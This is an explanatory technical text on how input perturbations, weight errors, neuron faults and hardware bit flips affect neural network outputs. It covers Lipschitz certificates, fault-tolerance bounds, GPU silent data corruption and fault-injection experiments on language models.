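At the input (1, 1), the two-layer network has scores (3, 2) and a margin of 1. Its layers have spectral norms of 3 and 2, so the product bound on its Lipschitz constant is 6, which gives a certified radius of 1/(√2 × 6), or 0.118. The true Lipschitz constant is 3, which gives a radius of 0.236. The two scores tie where 3 times the first input equals 2 times the second. The nearest point on that line is (0.77, 1.15), at a distance of 1/√13, or 0.277.

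The product bound is twice the true constant because the two layers stretch different directions. The first layer stretches a change by a factor of 3 only if the change lies along the first input, and the second layer stretches by a factor of 2 only along the second. The bound multiplies these factors even though no single change is stretched by both.

The remaining gap, from 0.236 to 0.277, comes from the √2. Perturbing the first input changes the scores by the full factor of 3, but only the first score moves. The certificate also covers a worse case that this network cannot produce, in which a change of the same size is split evenly between the two scores in opposite directions. Using the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores is more precise. Here the difference is 3 times the first input minus 2 times the second, so its constant is √13, and dividing the margin by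 √13 gives 0.277. Brau and colleagues trace this version to Hein and Andriushchenko.

A global Lipschitz constant also applies the steepest slope in the input space to every input, even where the network is less steep. At the input (−1, 1), the scores are (0, 2) and the margin is 2. Within a distance of 1 of this point, the first coordinate stays negative and the local constant is only 2.

| Input | Margin | Certified with the product bound, 6 | Certified with the global constant, 3 | Certified with the local constant | Distance to a tie |
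|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.277 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.236 | 0.471 | 0.707 | 1 |

A local Lipschitz constant can certify an input only if it holds throughout the certified ball. Measuring the steepness only at the input is not enough, because the network may be steeper a short distance away.

### A large margin on a steep network

Multiplying a network's last layer by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any answer. The Lipschitz constant also grows tenfold, so the certificates do not change. A margin therefore means little unless compared with the Lipschitz constant.

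Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and two networks. ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Since a margin can shrink by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, the network's Lipschitz constant L must be at least about 100. The other network has layers built to keep its constant at 1 or below, as a later section describes. Its certificate for the same image is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Although this margin is 30 times smaller, the answer is provably safe at more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 fails.

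Both distances are small. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. If these range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 0.24 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.004, or about one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The comparison also covers only one image, so it shows how a large margin can mislead but not how often that happens.

### Estimating the constant from above and below

For a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. A two-layer network then acts as the matrix W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that passes its value on and a 0 for each that outputs zero. The exact Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of W₂DW₁ over all patterns D that occur on some region of inputs. Twenty ReLUs have about a million possible patterns, and a thousand have about 10³⁰¹.

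Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers. Any algorithm that did it quickly for every such network would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Their proof starts from one of these problems, finding the point in a high-dimensional cube where a certain quadratic function is largest. They choose W₁ and W₂ so that the squared norm of W₂DW₁ equals the function's value at the corner given by D.

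Researchers therefore settle for estimates. Measuring the steepness at many inputs gives a lower bound, since a steeper place may lie between them, and multiplying the layers' norms gives an upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux compared both on small ReLU networks with two-dimensional inputs, where a fine grid of test points comes very close to the true constant. They also tested their own method, SeqLip, which takes neighbouring layers in pairs and computes the greatest amplification that any pattern of active ReLUs between them allows.

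| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is 5 times too large at four layers and more than 1,100 times too large at ten. Lower estimates can also be poor. Measuring the steepness only at the ten-layer network's data points gave 10.0, well below the 17.1 from the grid.

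Most of the excess has the same cause as in the two-layer example. The direction that one layer stretches most, once it has passed through the ReLUs, rarely lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealized case where each layer has a single dominant direction and these directions are random. Each set of ReLUs then cuts the bound by a factor of about π, so the four sets in a network with five linear layers cut it by about π⁴, or nearly 100. The reduction is smaller in trained networks. At ten layers, SeqLip cut the bound by a factor of 8, whereas the idealized case would give about 30,000.

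For larger networks, the estimates are too far apart to be of much use. For a ten-layer image network trained on MNIST, the product bound was 4.5 million, while the largest local constant found by a search was 108. For AlexNet, an early and influential image network, the product bound was 36 million. At that value, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.0000002, and changing one pixel value by one brightness step moves the input about 20,000 times that far. This does not prove that AlexNet is fragile. Scaman and Virmaux think its true constant is probably far lower, but they leave open how much lower.

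Abuduweili and Liu instead estimate the constant from a network's dimensions, treating the weights as random numbers. According to their formula, wider layers lower the constant and more varied weights raise it, while extra depth raises it only if the weights vary enough. The formula gives a typical value for random weights, and they assume without proof that it still holds after training. It may help an engineer choose a design, but it cannot support a certificate, which needs an upper bound.

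Underestimating L is dangerous because L is in the denominator of every certified radius, so the radius comes out too large. This can happen even with the spectral norm of a single matrix, which is usually computed by the power method. The method multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats, which turns the vector toward the direction of greatest stretch. For diag(3, 1), starting halfway between the two axes, the measured stretch is 2.24, then 2.98, then 2.9998. It approaches 3 from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach from above. They also cite Tobler and colleagues, who found errors in a widely used certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 percent of the MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within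 that radius.

### Attention has no global constant

The product bound needs a finite constant for every layer, but attention, the main component of transformers, does not have one. Language models and many image networks are transformers. An attention layer combines information from different tokens. For each token, it computes a dot product with every token, converts these numbers into proportions with softmax, and outputs an average weighted by the proportions. Unlike the fixed matrix in a linear layer, these proportions depend on the input, so the effect of changing one token grows with the size of the others.

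Kim and colleagues prove this with tokens that are single numbers x₁, …, x_N. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the tokens, where token j has a weight proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ) and a is a learned number. If xᵢ is 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. When xᵢ moves away from 0, the output changes at the rate

1/N + a · (variance of the tokens).

The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the rate. With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, R and −R, the variance is 2R²/3, so the rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 0.67. Kim and colleagues suggest that this could make training unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

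The proof relies on inputs of unlimited size. Attention is still locally Lipschitz, and it has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice, because a transformer's input space is finite. The size of the constant matters as much as its existence, however, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

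Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how fast the Lipschitz constant of attention can grow with the number of tokens. Transformers normalize each token before attention, which limits the length of its vector to some R that depends only on the network's weights. For n such tokens, the constant is at most C√n, where C depends on R and the attention layer's weights. On real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, they found that the local constant grew more like the fourth root of n. At that rate, four times as many tokens would raise it by about 41 percent, while the bound doubles. They also constructed inputs for which it grows as √n, so a guarantee for all inputs cannot use the lower rate.

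For sequences of any length, the best general bound grows roughly as R² times an exponential of R², and Castin and colleagues prove that it cannot be much improved. The common form of normalization divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries, so the layer also becomes steeper without limit as that deviation approaches zero. Kim and colleagues propose an attention layer based on distances instead of dot products, which has a global Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens. Even so, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

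### Random noise does far less

A certificate covers the worst perturbation of a given size, but sensor noise is almost never the worst perturbation. As with the weighted sum described earlier, if the decision boundary is flat near an input, random noise must be about √d times as large as the distance to the boundary to change the answer, where d is the number of inputs. For the CIFAR-10 image above, √d is 55. If the boundary near it is flat, random noise would need a norm of about 3.9 to change ResNet-56's answer, compared with 0.07 for the worst perturbation.

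Fawzi proves that the worst perturbation within m randomly drawn directions must be about √(d/m) times the overall worst-case size. With 1 percent of the directions available, a perturbation only 10 times the worst-case size is enough. Fawzi checked the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m between d/100 and d, and the average size needed was always within 10 percent of the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* extends the analysis to noise that affects only a few inputs, to correlated noise and to rounding.

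The proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat over the distance the noise covers. Fawzi could not measure the curvature in so many dimensions, so he plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where the regions of several classes met. The slices are indirect evidence of flatness, although the accuracy of the predictions also supports it.

Noise with a pattern can be more harmful than random noise. In one demonstration, Fawzi perturbed a photograph using only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled. The words were invisible, but the network labelled the photograph a pineapple. An engineer who relies on the √d factor therefore needs reason to believe that the errors are random.

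When input changes are random, a probability is more informative than a certificate. Suppose each input of the two-layer network at (1, 1) carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the scores then varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √13, or 0.36, and the answer changes when the difference falls by more than 1, which happens about 0.3 percent of the time. The noise is larger than the distance to the boundary, 0.277, about 2 percent of the time, but it usually points in a direction that doesn't carry the input across. With thousands of inputs instead of two, the gap between these two percentages becomes very large.

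### A stable answer can be wrong

The proof of the certificate does not use the true label. If the correct answer at (1, 1) is the second one, the two-layer network is wrong there, and its certificate of 0.236 guarantees that it stays wrong for every perturbation smaller than 0.236. A larger margin would extend the region where the network is guaranteed to be wrong.

Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so measuring it requires a labelled test set. In use, inputs have no labels, and a certificate for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer while the network is running, and no current method comes close to that.

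## How changes in the weights reach the output

Unlike an input error, an error in a stored weight affects the output for every input. In the two-layer network with matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 2), the scores tie where 3 times the first input equals 2 times the second. If the 3 becomes 2.9, this line moves, and the answer changes for every input between the old line and the new one. For example, at the input (1, 1.48) the scores go from (3, 2.96) to (2.9, 2.96), which changes the answer. At (1, 1) they go from (3, 2) to (2.9, 2), and the answer stays the same. Any weight change that moves the decision boundary changes the answer for some possible inputs, so a guarantee about weights must specify which inputs it covers.

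Many networks also use each weight repeatedly in a single run. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, and a language model applies the same matrices to every token. Suppose a later layer averages the results from 10,000 positions. If each position had its own random error, most of these errors would cancel, and the average would be off by about a hundredth of a typical error. But if one shared weight is too high by *u*, the result at every position shifts by *u* times the value arriving there. After a ReLU, none of those values is negative, so the shifts all have the same sign and don't cancel.

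### The first-order estimate

Suppose a weight multiplies an incoming value *y*, and the weight is off by a small amount *u*. The sum that this weight feeds into changes by *uy*. The later layers pass the change on to the scores, and the margin changes at some rate *g* for each unit of change in that sum. The margin therefore changes by about *u·y·g*. When several weights have errors, their effects add up:

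change in margin ≈ Σ u·y·g.

The estimate is called first-order because it leaves out products of two or more errors. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training to find how each weight affects the loss, computes *g* for every layer in one backward pass. Finding the sensitivity of all the weights at one input therefore takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

At the input (1, 1), the two-layer network has intermediate values (3, 1) and a margin of 1. Dividing the margin by the size of each weight's rate gives the change in that weight alone that would tie the scores:

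| Weight | Incoming value, y | Rate of later layers, g | Change in margin per unit of weight | Change that ties the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | lower it by 1 |
| First layer, 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | raise it by 1/2 |
| Second layer, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | lower it by 1/3 |
| Second layer, 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | raise it by 1 |

These four values are exact because the margin is linear in any one weight while the intermediate values stay positive. The weight of 1 in the second layer is the most sensitive because it multiplies the largest incoming value. The differences are smaller in percentage terms. Both weights that lead to the first score must fall by a third, and both weights that lead to the second must rise by half. Percentages suit floating-point rounding because its error is proportional to the size of the number.

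### Early work on weight errors

*Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* (Yeung, Cloete and colleagues, 2010) traces this kind of analysis to the 1960s, when Bernard Widrow studied how often weight errors lead to wrong classifications. His networks used Adalines, units that take inputs of +1 or −1 and output the sign of their weighted sum. The first-order estimate is useless for an Adaline because the unit's output stays constant until the sum crosses zero and then jumps.

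Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, approximated the probability that an output unit gives the wrong sign. This probability rises with the percentage change in the weights and with the number of layers. It hardly depends on the number of units per layer or weights per unit if both are about 100 or more.

If a unit has many random inputs, the probability that weight errors change the sign of its output is roughly the angle between the original and perturbed weight vectors, divided by 180 degrees. Random errors a tenth as large as the weights turn the vector by 5.7 degrees, so the probability is 3.2 percent however many weights there are. Units in the second layer have their own weight errors and also receive 3.2 percent of their inputs with the wrong sign, so about 12 percent of their outputs have the wrong sign. In the third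 layer, the rate is about 23 percent if errors in different units are independent.

Errors grow this quickly because a threshold unit whose weighted sum only just crosses zero passes on an error of 2, the full distance between −1 and +1. Sigmoid units avoid this problem by replacing the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. In *The selection of weight accuracies for Madalines*, Piché (1995) found that networks of threshold units needed more accurate weights than networks of sigmoid units for the same variance in the output error.

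### Neurons that stop or send arbitrary values

A hardware fault can disable a whole neuron (one entry of a layer's output, along with the weights that produce it). The mildest case is a crash, in which the neuron outputs zero. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, pointed out that a failed neuron can do much more damage by sending a wrong value instead of zero.

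El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived a bound for both cases. They considered a network with a single numerical output, whose neurons normally output values between 0 and 1. The task allows an error of at most ε, and the network without faults has an error of at most ε′, where ε′ < ε. Faults must therefore add no more than ε − ε′ to the error.

With one layer of neurons, the output is a weighted sum of their values. A crash removes at most 1 times the neuron's weight, so the network tolerates any set of crashes up to

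(ε − ε′) / w,

where *w* is the largest weight in absolute value. If the task allows an error of 0.10, the network achieves 0.05 and *w* is 0.01, any five neurons can crash. The bound is tight when some input makes the most heavily weighted neurons all output nearly 1 while the network's own error is at its largest and in the same direction.

With L layers, each fault also passes through the later ones. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the total change in the output by

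C · Σ_l f_l · K^(L−l) · w_(L+1) · Π_(k=l+1…L) (N_k − f_k) · w_k.

Here f_l is the number of faulty neurons in layer *l*, and C limits how far each faulty value can be from the intended one. Every later layer *k* multiplies the error by N_k − f_k, the number of working neurons that pass the error on; w_k, the largest weight entering the layer; and K, the Lipschitz constant of each neuron's activation function (1/4 for the standard sigmoid). The largest weight leading to the output is w_(L+1). The sum adds the contributions of faults in different layers.

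For example, a network might have two layers of 100 neurons, with K = 1/4 and weights of at most 0.1 into the second layer and at most 0.01 into the output. If one neuron in the second layer crashes, the output changes by at most 0.01. If one in the first layer crashes, all 100 neurons in the second can change, and the bound is 1/4 × 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.025. Each extra layer of this kind multiplies the bound by 2.5. In a ten-layer network, the bound for one crash in the first layer is 38, although the last 100 neurons together can't change the output by more than 1. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, for the same reason as the product of spectral norms.

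El Mhamdi and Guerraoui introduce C as the largest value that a faulty neuron can send, but the proof requires C to bound the deviation from the intended value. If a neuron should send 1 and sends −C, the deviation is C + 1. When a neuron crashes, the deviation is at most 1. If nothing limits what a faulty neuron can send, no network can tolerate even one such neuron, because a large enough value outweighs all the others. ReLU has no upper limit, and the bf16 number format limits its output only at about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

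The same reasoning covers faulty connections. If a connection adds an error λ to a neuron's sum, the neuron's output changes by at most Kλ, so an engineer can treat the connection as a small fault in the neuron it feeds. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also replace C with a separate limit for each layer to cover reduced numerical precision. If all 200 neurons in the two-layer example are off by up to 0.001, the output changes by at most 0.0035. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume that connections fail independently, but in a convolutional network, an error in one stored weight affects every connection that uses it.

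### Random failures

These bounds assume that the faults occur in the worst places. In 2019, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and two others studied random crashes, where each neuron in a given layer crashes independently with probability *p*. Their paper introduced (ε, δ)-fault tolerance, which means that the probability of the loss increasing by ε or more is at most δ.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that computing the average error from such crashes is NP-hard, even if the answer only has to be approximate and the number of layers is fixed. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list of integers add up to zero. The number of subsets doubles with each number added to the list. They build a small network that takes the list as its input and outputs 1 if the sum is zero and 0 otherwise. When an input crashes, its number is removed from the list, so the average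 output over all crashes depends on whether any subset adds up to zero. (The sum is also zero when every input crashes, but the probability of that is known and can be subtracted.)

This result doesn't rule out estimating the average loss by random trials. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, simulating 10,000 sets of crashes gives an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.005. The proof avoids this case by multiplying the network's output by an enormous factor, so that even an extremely rare combination of crashes greatly affects the average.

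To get a fast formula, El-Mhamdi and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Crashes are rare, with *p* no more than about 0.0001 to 0.001.
- Each layer has at least about 100 neurons.
- As the layers get wider, the network approaches a continuous limit in which neighbouring neurons compute nearly the same thing. Its first and second derivatives stay bounded, so the influence of each neuron shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where *n* is the width of the layer.

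Let aᵢ be the first-order estimate of the change in the output if neuron *i* crashes, which is minus its value times the rate at which the output depends on it. For crashes in one layer, the error Δ then has

mean ≈ p · Σ aᵢ and variance ≈ p · Σ aᵢ².

The remaining terms are of order r² for the mean and r³ for the variance, where r = p + 1/n. Computing both formulas takes about as long as one run of the network. The guarantee on the variance applies when 1/n lies between p² and p. For p = 0.001, this means layers of 1,000 to 1,000,000 neurons.

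### Spreading a computation over many neurons

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the formulas with two simple networks, each with *n* inputs equal to 1. One outputs the average of its inputs, and the other outputs only its first input. Without faults, both output 1. In the first network each aᵢ is −1/n, so the error has a mean of −p and a variance of p/n. In the second network a₁ is −1 and the others are 0, so the mean is again −p but the variance is p.

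With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, both networks lose 0.001 on average. The standard deviation of the loss is about 0.001 for the averaging network and 0.032 for the single-input network. The single-input network loses its whole output once in a thousand cases and is otherwise exact. The averaging network has at least one crash in 63 percent of cases, but each crash adds only 0.001 to the loss. It loses 0.01 or more about once in nine million cases.

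Spreading a computation over many neurons therefore replaces rare, large errors with frequent, small ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the output can change before the application fails. The averaging network is far safer if the application can accept a change of 0.01, but if it can't accept even 0.0005, the averaging network fails in 63 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for the single-input network.

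Spreading also helps less against the worst faults than against random ones. If a designer replaces every neuron with two that have half the weight, the bound for one layer allows twice as many crashes, but the tolerated share of neurons stays the same. When crashes are random, the same replacement halves the variance.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues turn a mean and a variance into an (ε, δ) guarantee with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can be far from its mean. If the expected increase in loss is μ, then δ is the variance divided by (ε − μ)². When the loss is the lost output and ε = 0.01, δ is 0.012 for the averaging network, although the true probability is about 0.0000001. For the single-input network δ is 12, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The inequality is this loose because it doesn't use the shape of the distribution.

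Real networks fall between these two cases. Dzwonczyk (1991), in *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, described a common conjecture that networks are inherently fault tolerant because they store information across many weights, and noted that nobody had yet measured this. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, an early study, found that fault tolerance is not automatic and requires a suitable learning method. The single-input network shows why, since it has 999 spare inputs but does not use them.

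The effect of a faulty weight also depends on the kind of fault. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989) studied a type of network in which nearby inputs share many of their weights. More sharing made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at an extreme value. A likely reason is that with more sharing, each lost weight contributes less to the output, while each stuck weight distorts the output for more inputs.

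The experiments of El-Mhamdi and colleagues support the variance formula better than the formula for the mean. They trained small sigmoid networks on MNIST with different amounts of dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, and checked whether each formula ranked the networks by amount of dropout. The variance formula put 3.6 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 31.7 percent for a variance based on spectral norms. The formula for the mean got 40.8 percent wrong, not much better than guessing. In other tests on MNIST, the variance fell in proportion to 1/n as they widened a layer.

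Training tends to make the average loss over the data less sensitive to small weight changes. At a minimum of that loss, its gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so they have no first-order effect on it. The loss on individual inputs still changes, but the increases and decreases cancel to first order. An average loss that barely changes is therefore weak evidence that individual outputs have stayed the same.

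### Margin bounds in weight space

For a single input, the margin gives a certificate for weights much like the one for inputs. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that a weight change U can't alter a correct answer if

‖U‖ < m / (√2 · L),

where *m* is the margin and L is now the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the weights, with the input held fixed. ‖U‖ is the Euclidean norm of all the weight changes taken as one long vector. The theorem covers changes in any number of layers and applies to any architecture for which such an L exists.

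If only the last layer changes, L is the norm of the vector entering it. In the two-layer network at (1, 1), that vector is (3, 1) with norm √10, which gives a radius of 1/√20, or 0.224. This equals the size of the smallest change to the last layer that ties the scores, if the zeros in its matrix can also change. The factor √2 doesn't make the radius smaller than necessary here, because the last layer has separate weights for each score and an error can move the two scores equally in opposite directions.

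When both layers change, no single L holds for all weights, because the scores contain products of weights and become steeper as the weights grow. The certificate then needs an L that holds for every weight change within the radius. For the two-layer network, the local constant is √18, or 4.24, at the original weights, and it stays below 4.56 for all changes of norm up to 0.155. Since 1/(√2 × 4.56) is just over 0.155, all of these changes are safe. The first-order estimate of the distance to the nearest tie is 1/√30, or 0.183, and substituting the weights confirms that one change of that size reduces the margin to less than 0.005.

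Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, measure weight changes in the max norm instead, so every weight in a layer may change by up to ε. For a change in any layer before the last, their bound on the change in the gap between two scores is the product of ε, the sum of the absolute values of that layer's inputs, the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer between it and the last, and the sum of absolute differences between the last layer's weights for the two scores. If the last layer changes, the bound is 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs.

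In the two-layer network, changes to the first layer reduce the margin by at most ε × 2 × 3, or 6ε, and changes to the second by at most 2ε × 4, or 8ε. Both limits can be reached. If all eight matrix entries change by ε in the worst directions, the margin falls by 14ε, and the scores tie at ε = 1/14, or 0.071. If only the most sensitive weight changes, a tie requires a change of 1/3, almost five times as much. Rounding usually leaves zeros unchanged, so it would affect only four of the eight entries.

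Weng, Zhao and colleagues had already computed certified regions for weights and connected them to quantization in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*. Tsai and colleagues say this method needs an extra optimization step and more computation.

Worst-case certificates of this kind are hard to use on modern networks because the networks are so large. If a billion weights each have an error of 0.0001, the Euclidean norm of the whole change is about 3.2. A certificate with a smaller radius doesn't cover that change, even though rounding errors are very unlikely to line up in the worst direction.

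### Where small-change estimates fail

The first-order estimate uses the slope at the original weights, but ReLU has a kink where the slope changes suddenly. At the input (−1, 1), the two-layer network has scores (0, 2), and the first intermediate value is zero because ReLU removes the −3. The estimated effect of changing the first layer's weight of 3 is therefore zero, which is correct until the weight falls below zero. If a bit flip changes the weight to −3, the first intermediate value becomes 3, the scores become (3, 2) and the answer changes. Lipschitz bounds remain valid across a kink because they limit the slope on both sides of it.

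El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that their guarantee requires smooth activation functions and fails for ReLU because of its kink at zero. But they report that their formulas correctly predicted the size of the error on VGG16, a large image network that uses ReLU. Many small kinks may average out in a wide layer, but this is an observation about particular networks and can't be used as a guarantee.

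Even in a smooth network, a first-order estimate can miss the effect of a large fault. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs (x − α)², where *x* is its input and α is a constant. At x = α, the output and its slope are both zero, so the first-order estimate of any fault's effect is zero. If the input crashes to 0, however, the output becomes α². Their third assumption excludes this network because its output depends on a single neuron that is very different from its neighbours.

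The estimate can be far off when many weights change at once, even if each change is small. In a chain of 50 layers that each multiply a single number by a weight of 1, raising every weight by 1 percent increases the output by 64 percent, while the estimate is 50 percent. Raising every weight by 10 percent makes the output 117 times the original, while the estimate is 6 times.

Testing one fault at a time can also miss failures caused by two faults together. Suppose part of a network computes the larger of two values, and both are normally 1. If only one drops to zero, the result is still 1, so a test of single faults finds no weakness, but if both drop to zero, the result is zero.

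## Bit flips and silent hardware errors

One flipped bit is about the smallest fault a memory chip can have, but the resulting change in a weight can be tiny or enormous. A computer stores the weight 0.5 in bf16 as 2⁻¹ × 1.0. Flipping one of its 16 bits can have these effects:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
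| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

If one bit flips in a weight of 0.5 stored in bfloat16, 15 of the 16 possible flips leave the weight between −0.5 and 1. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. The same flip would increase almost any weight below 1 in absolute value by that factor, because its top exponent bit is 0.

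If that bit is 1, the flip shrinks the weight instead. In the two-layer network from earlier sections, the first layer's weight of 3 would fall to about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. At the input (1, 1), the scores would go from (3, 2) to (0, 2), as if the connection were missing. The same flip would turn the first layer's weight of 1 into infinity. The second score would then be infinite, and the first would be NaN ("not a number", a code for undefined results) because computing it multiplies infinity by a zero in the second layer's matrix.

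The number format limits how bad a flip can be. In float16, the 16-bit format with the shorter exponent, the worst flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Weights stored as 8-bit integers share a fixed scale, so no flip can move one outside the range that scale allows. The certificates in the previous section cover only weight changes within a small radius, and a flip that produces a weight of 10³⁸ is far outside it.

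### Where the faults come from

High-energy particles, such as cosmic rays, can cause transient faults by flipping a bit in a healthy chip. Both transient and permanent faults can lead to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 graphics processors (GPUs) that silently corrupted data in training clusters at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Tests before deployment exposed only a quarter of the cases. Another quarter appeared within two months of use, another tenth within six months, and the remaining 40 percent after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU began making errors, they usually became more frequent.

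A defective GPU can still produce correct results nearly all the time. Zheng and colleagues reran the workloads that had revealed the defects and found that the share of wrong results ranged from one in a hundred million to 100 percent. One GPU made errors only when input values fell in certain ranges. Its errors were below 0.001, while those of another GPU were millions of times larger.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and collected about 600 million corrupted values. Zeros made up 50.7 percent of them, ordinary but wrong numbers 48.3 percent, and infinities or NaN 1.0 percent. Software that checks only for infinities and NaN would therefore miss nearly all of these errors. Zeros were so common partly because the test started with zeros in the output memory, and faults in the control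 circuits often stopped the GPU from overwriting them.

Fewer than 40 percent of the ordinary wrong numbers differed from the right one by a single bit, and exponent bits changed less often than mantissa bits. Most experiments on neural networks flip one or two bits at random positions. Random flips are a reasonable model of a particle strike in memory but a poor model of a defective arithmetic circuit, and they probably produce extreme values too often.

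### What error-correcting memory catches and misses

Data-centre GPUs store extra check bits with the data in their memory. The usual scheme can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of error logs from a cluster with 1,168 GPUs. These GPUs correct single flips without logging them. After a double flip, the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. Two of the three GPU models in the cluster, the A100 and the H100, can also stop the programs that were using that row.

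These mechanisms limited the effect on running programs in 70.6 percent of double-flip cases. In one case where they failed, the memory kept producing errors for 17 days because nobody noticed and reset the GPU. Even so, the average time between memory errors was more than 30 times as long as between errors in the rest of the GPU hardware. This comparison covers only errors the hardware reported, not silent ones.

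Check bits show whether data has changed since the computer stored it, so they can't detect a value that was already wrong. If an arithmetic circuit computes 7 instead of 5, the memory stores the 7 with check bits that match. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between a GPU's count of memory errors and its silent corruption. Clock speeds and temperatures on the affected GPUs also looked the same as on healthy ones.

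Errors in memory can also go undetected, because error correction may miss three or more flips in one group of bits and does not fully protect every part of a chip. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of ByteDance's clusters, describes a single flipped bit in GPU memory that error correction should have repaired but did not report.

### One flipped bit in a language model

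For *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) built LLMFI, a tool that flips a chosen bit while a language model is running. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, which have 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, on 13 tasks in reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. In each run they flipped one bit, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate value, at a random place in the model. They repeated this ten times for every question and always took the model's highest-scoring token, so that any difference in the output came from the flipped bit.

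They also varied when the fault occurred. A language model first reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in the KV cache for later use. It then produces the first token of its answer, and then the rest one at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models, for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Task and place of the flip | No fault | While reading the prompt | At the first token | At a later token |
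|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, intermediate value | 83.7 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| BoolQ, weight | 83.7 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| HumanEval, intermediate value | 42.4 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval, weight | 42.4 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 41.9 |

On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so later faults make no difference. In programs, which are longer, a faulty weight does more damage than a faulty intermediate value because the model keeps using the weight for every token that follows. The accuracies are for runs that all contain a fault, whereas nearly all runs on healthy hardware contain none.

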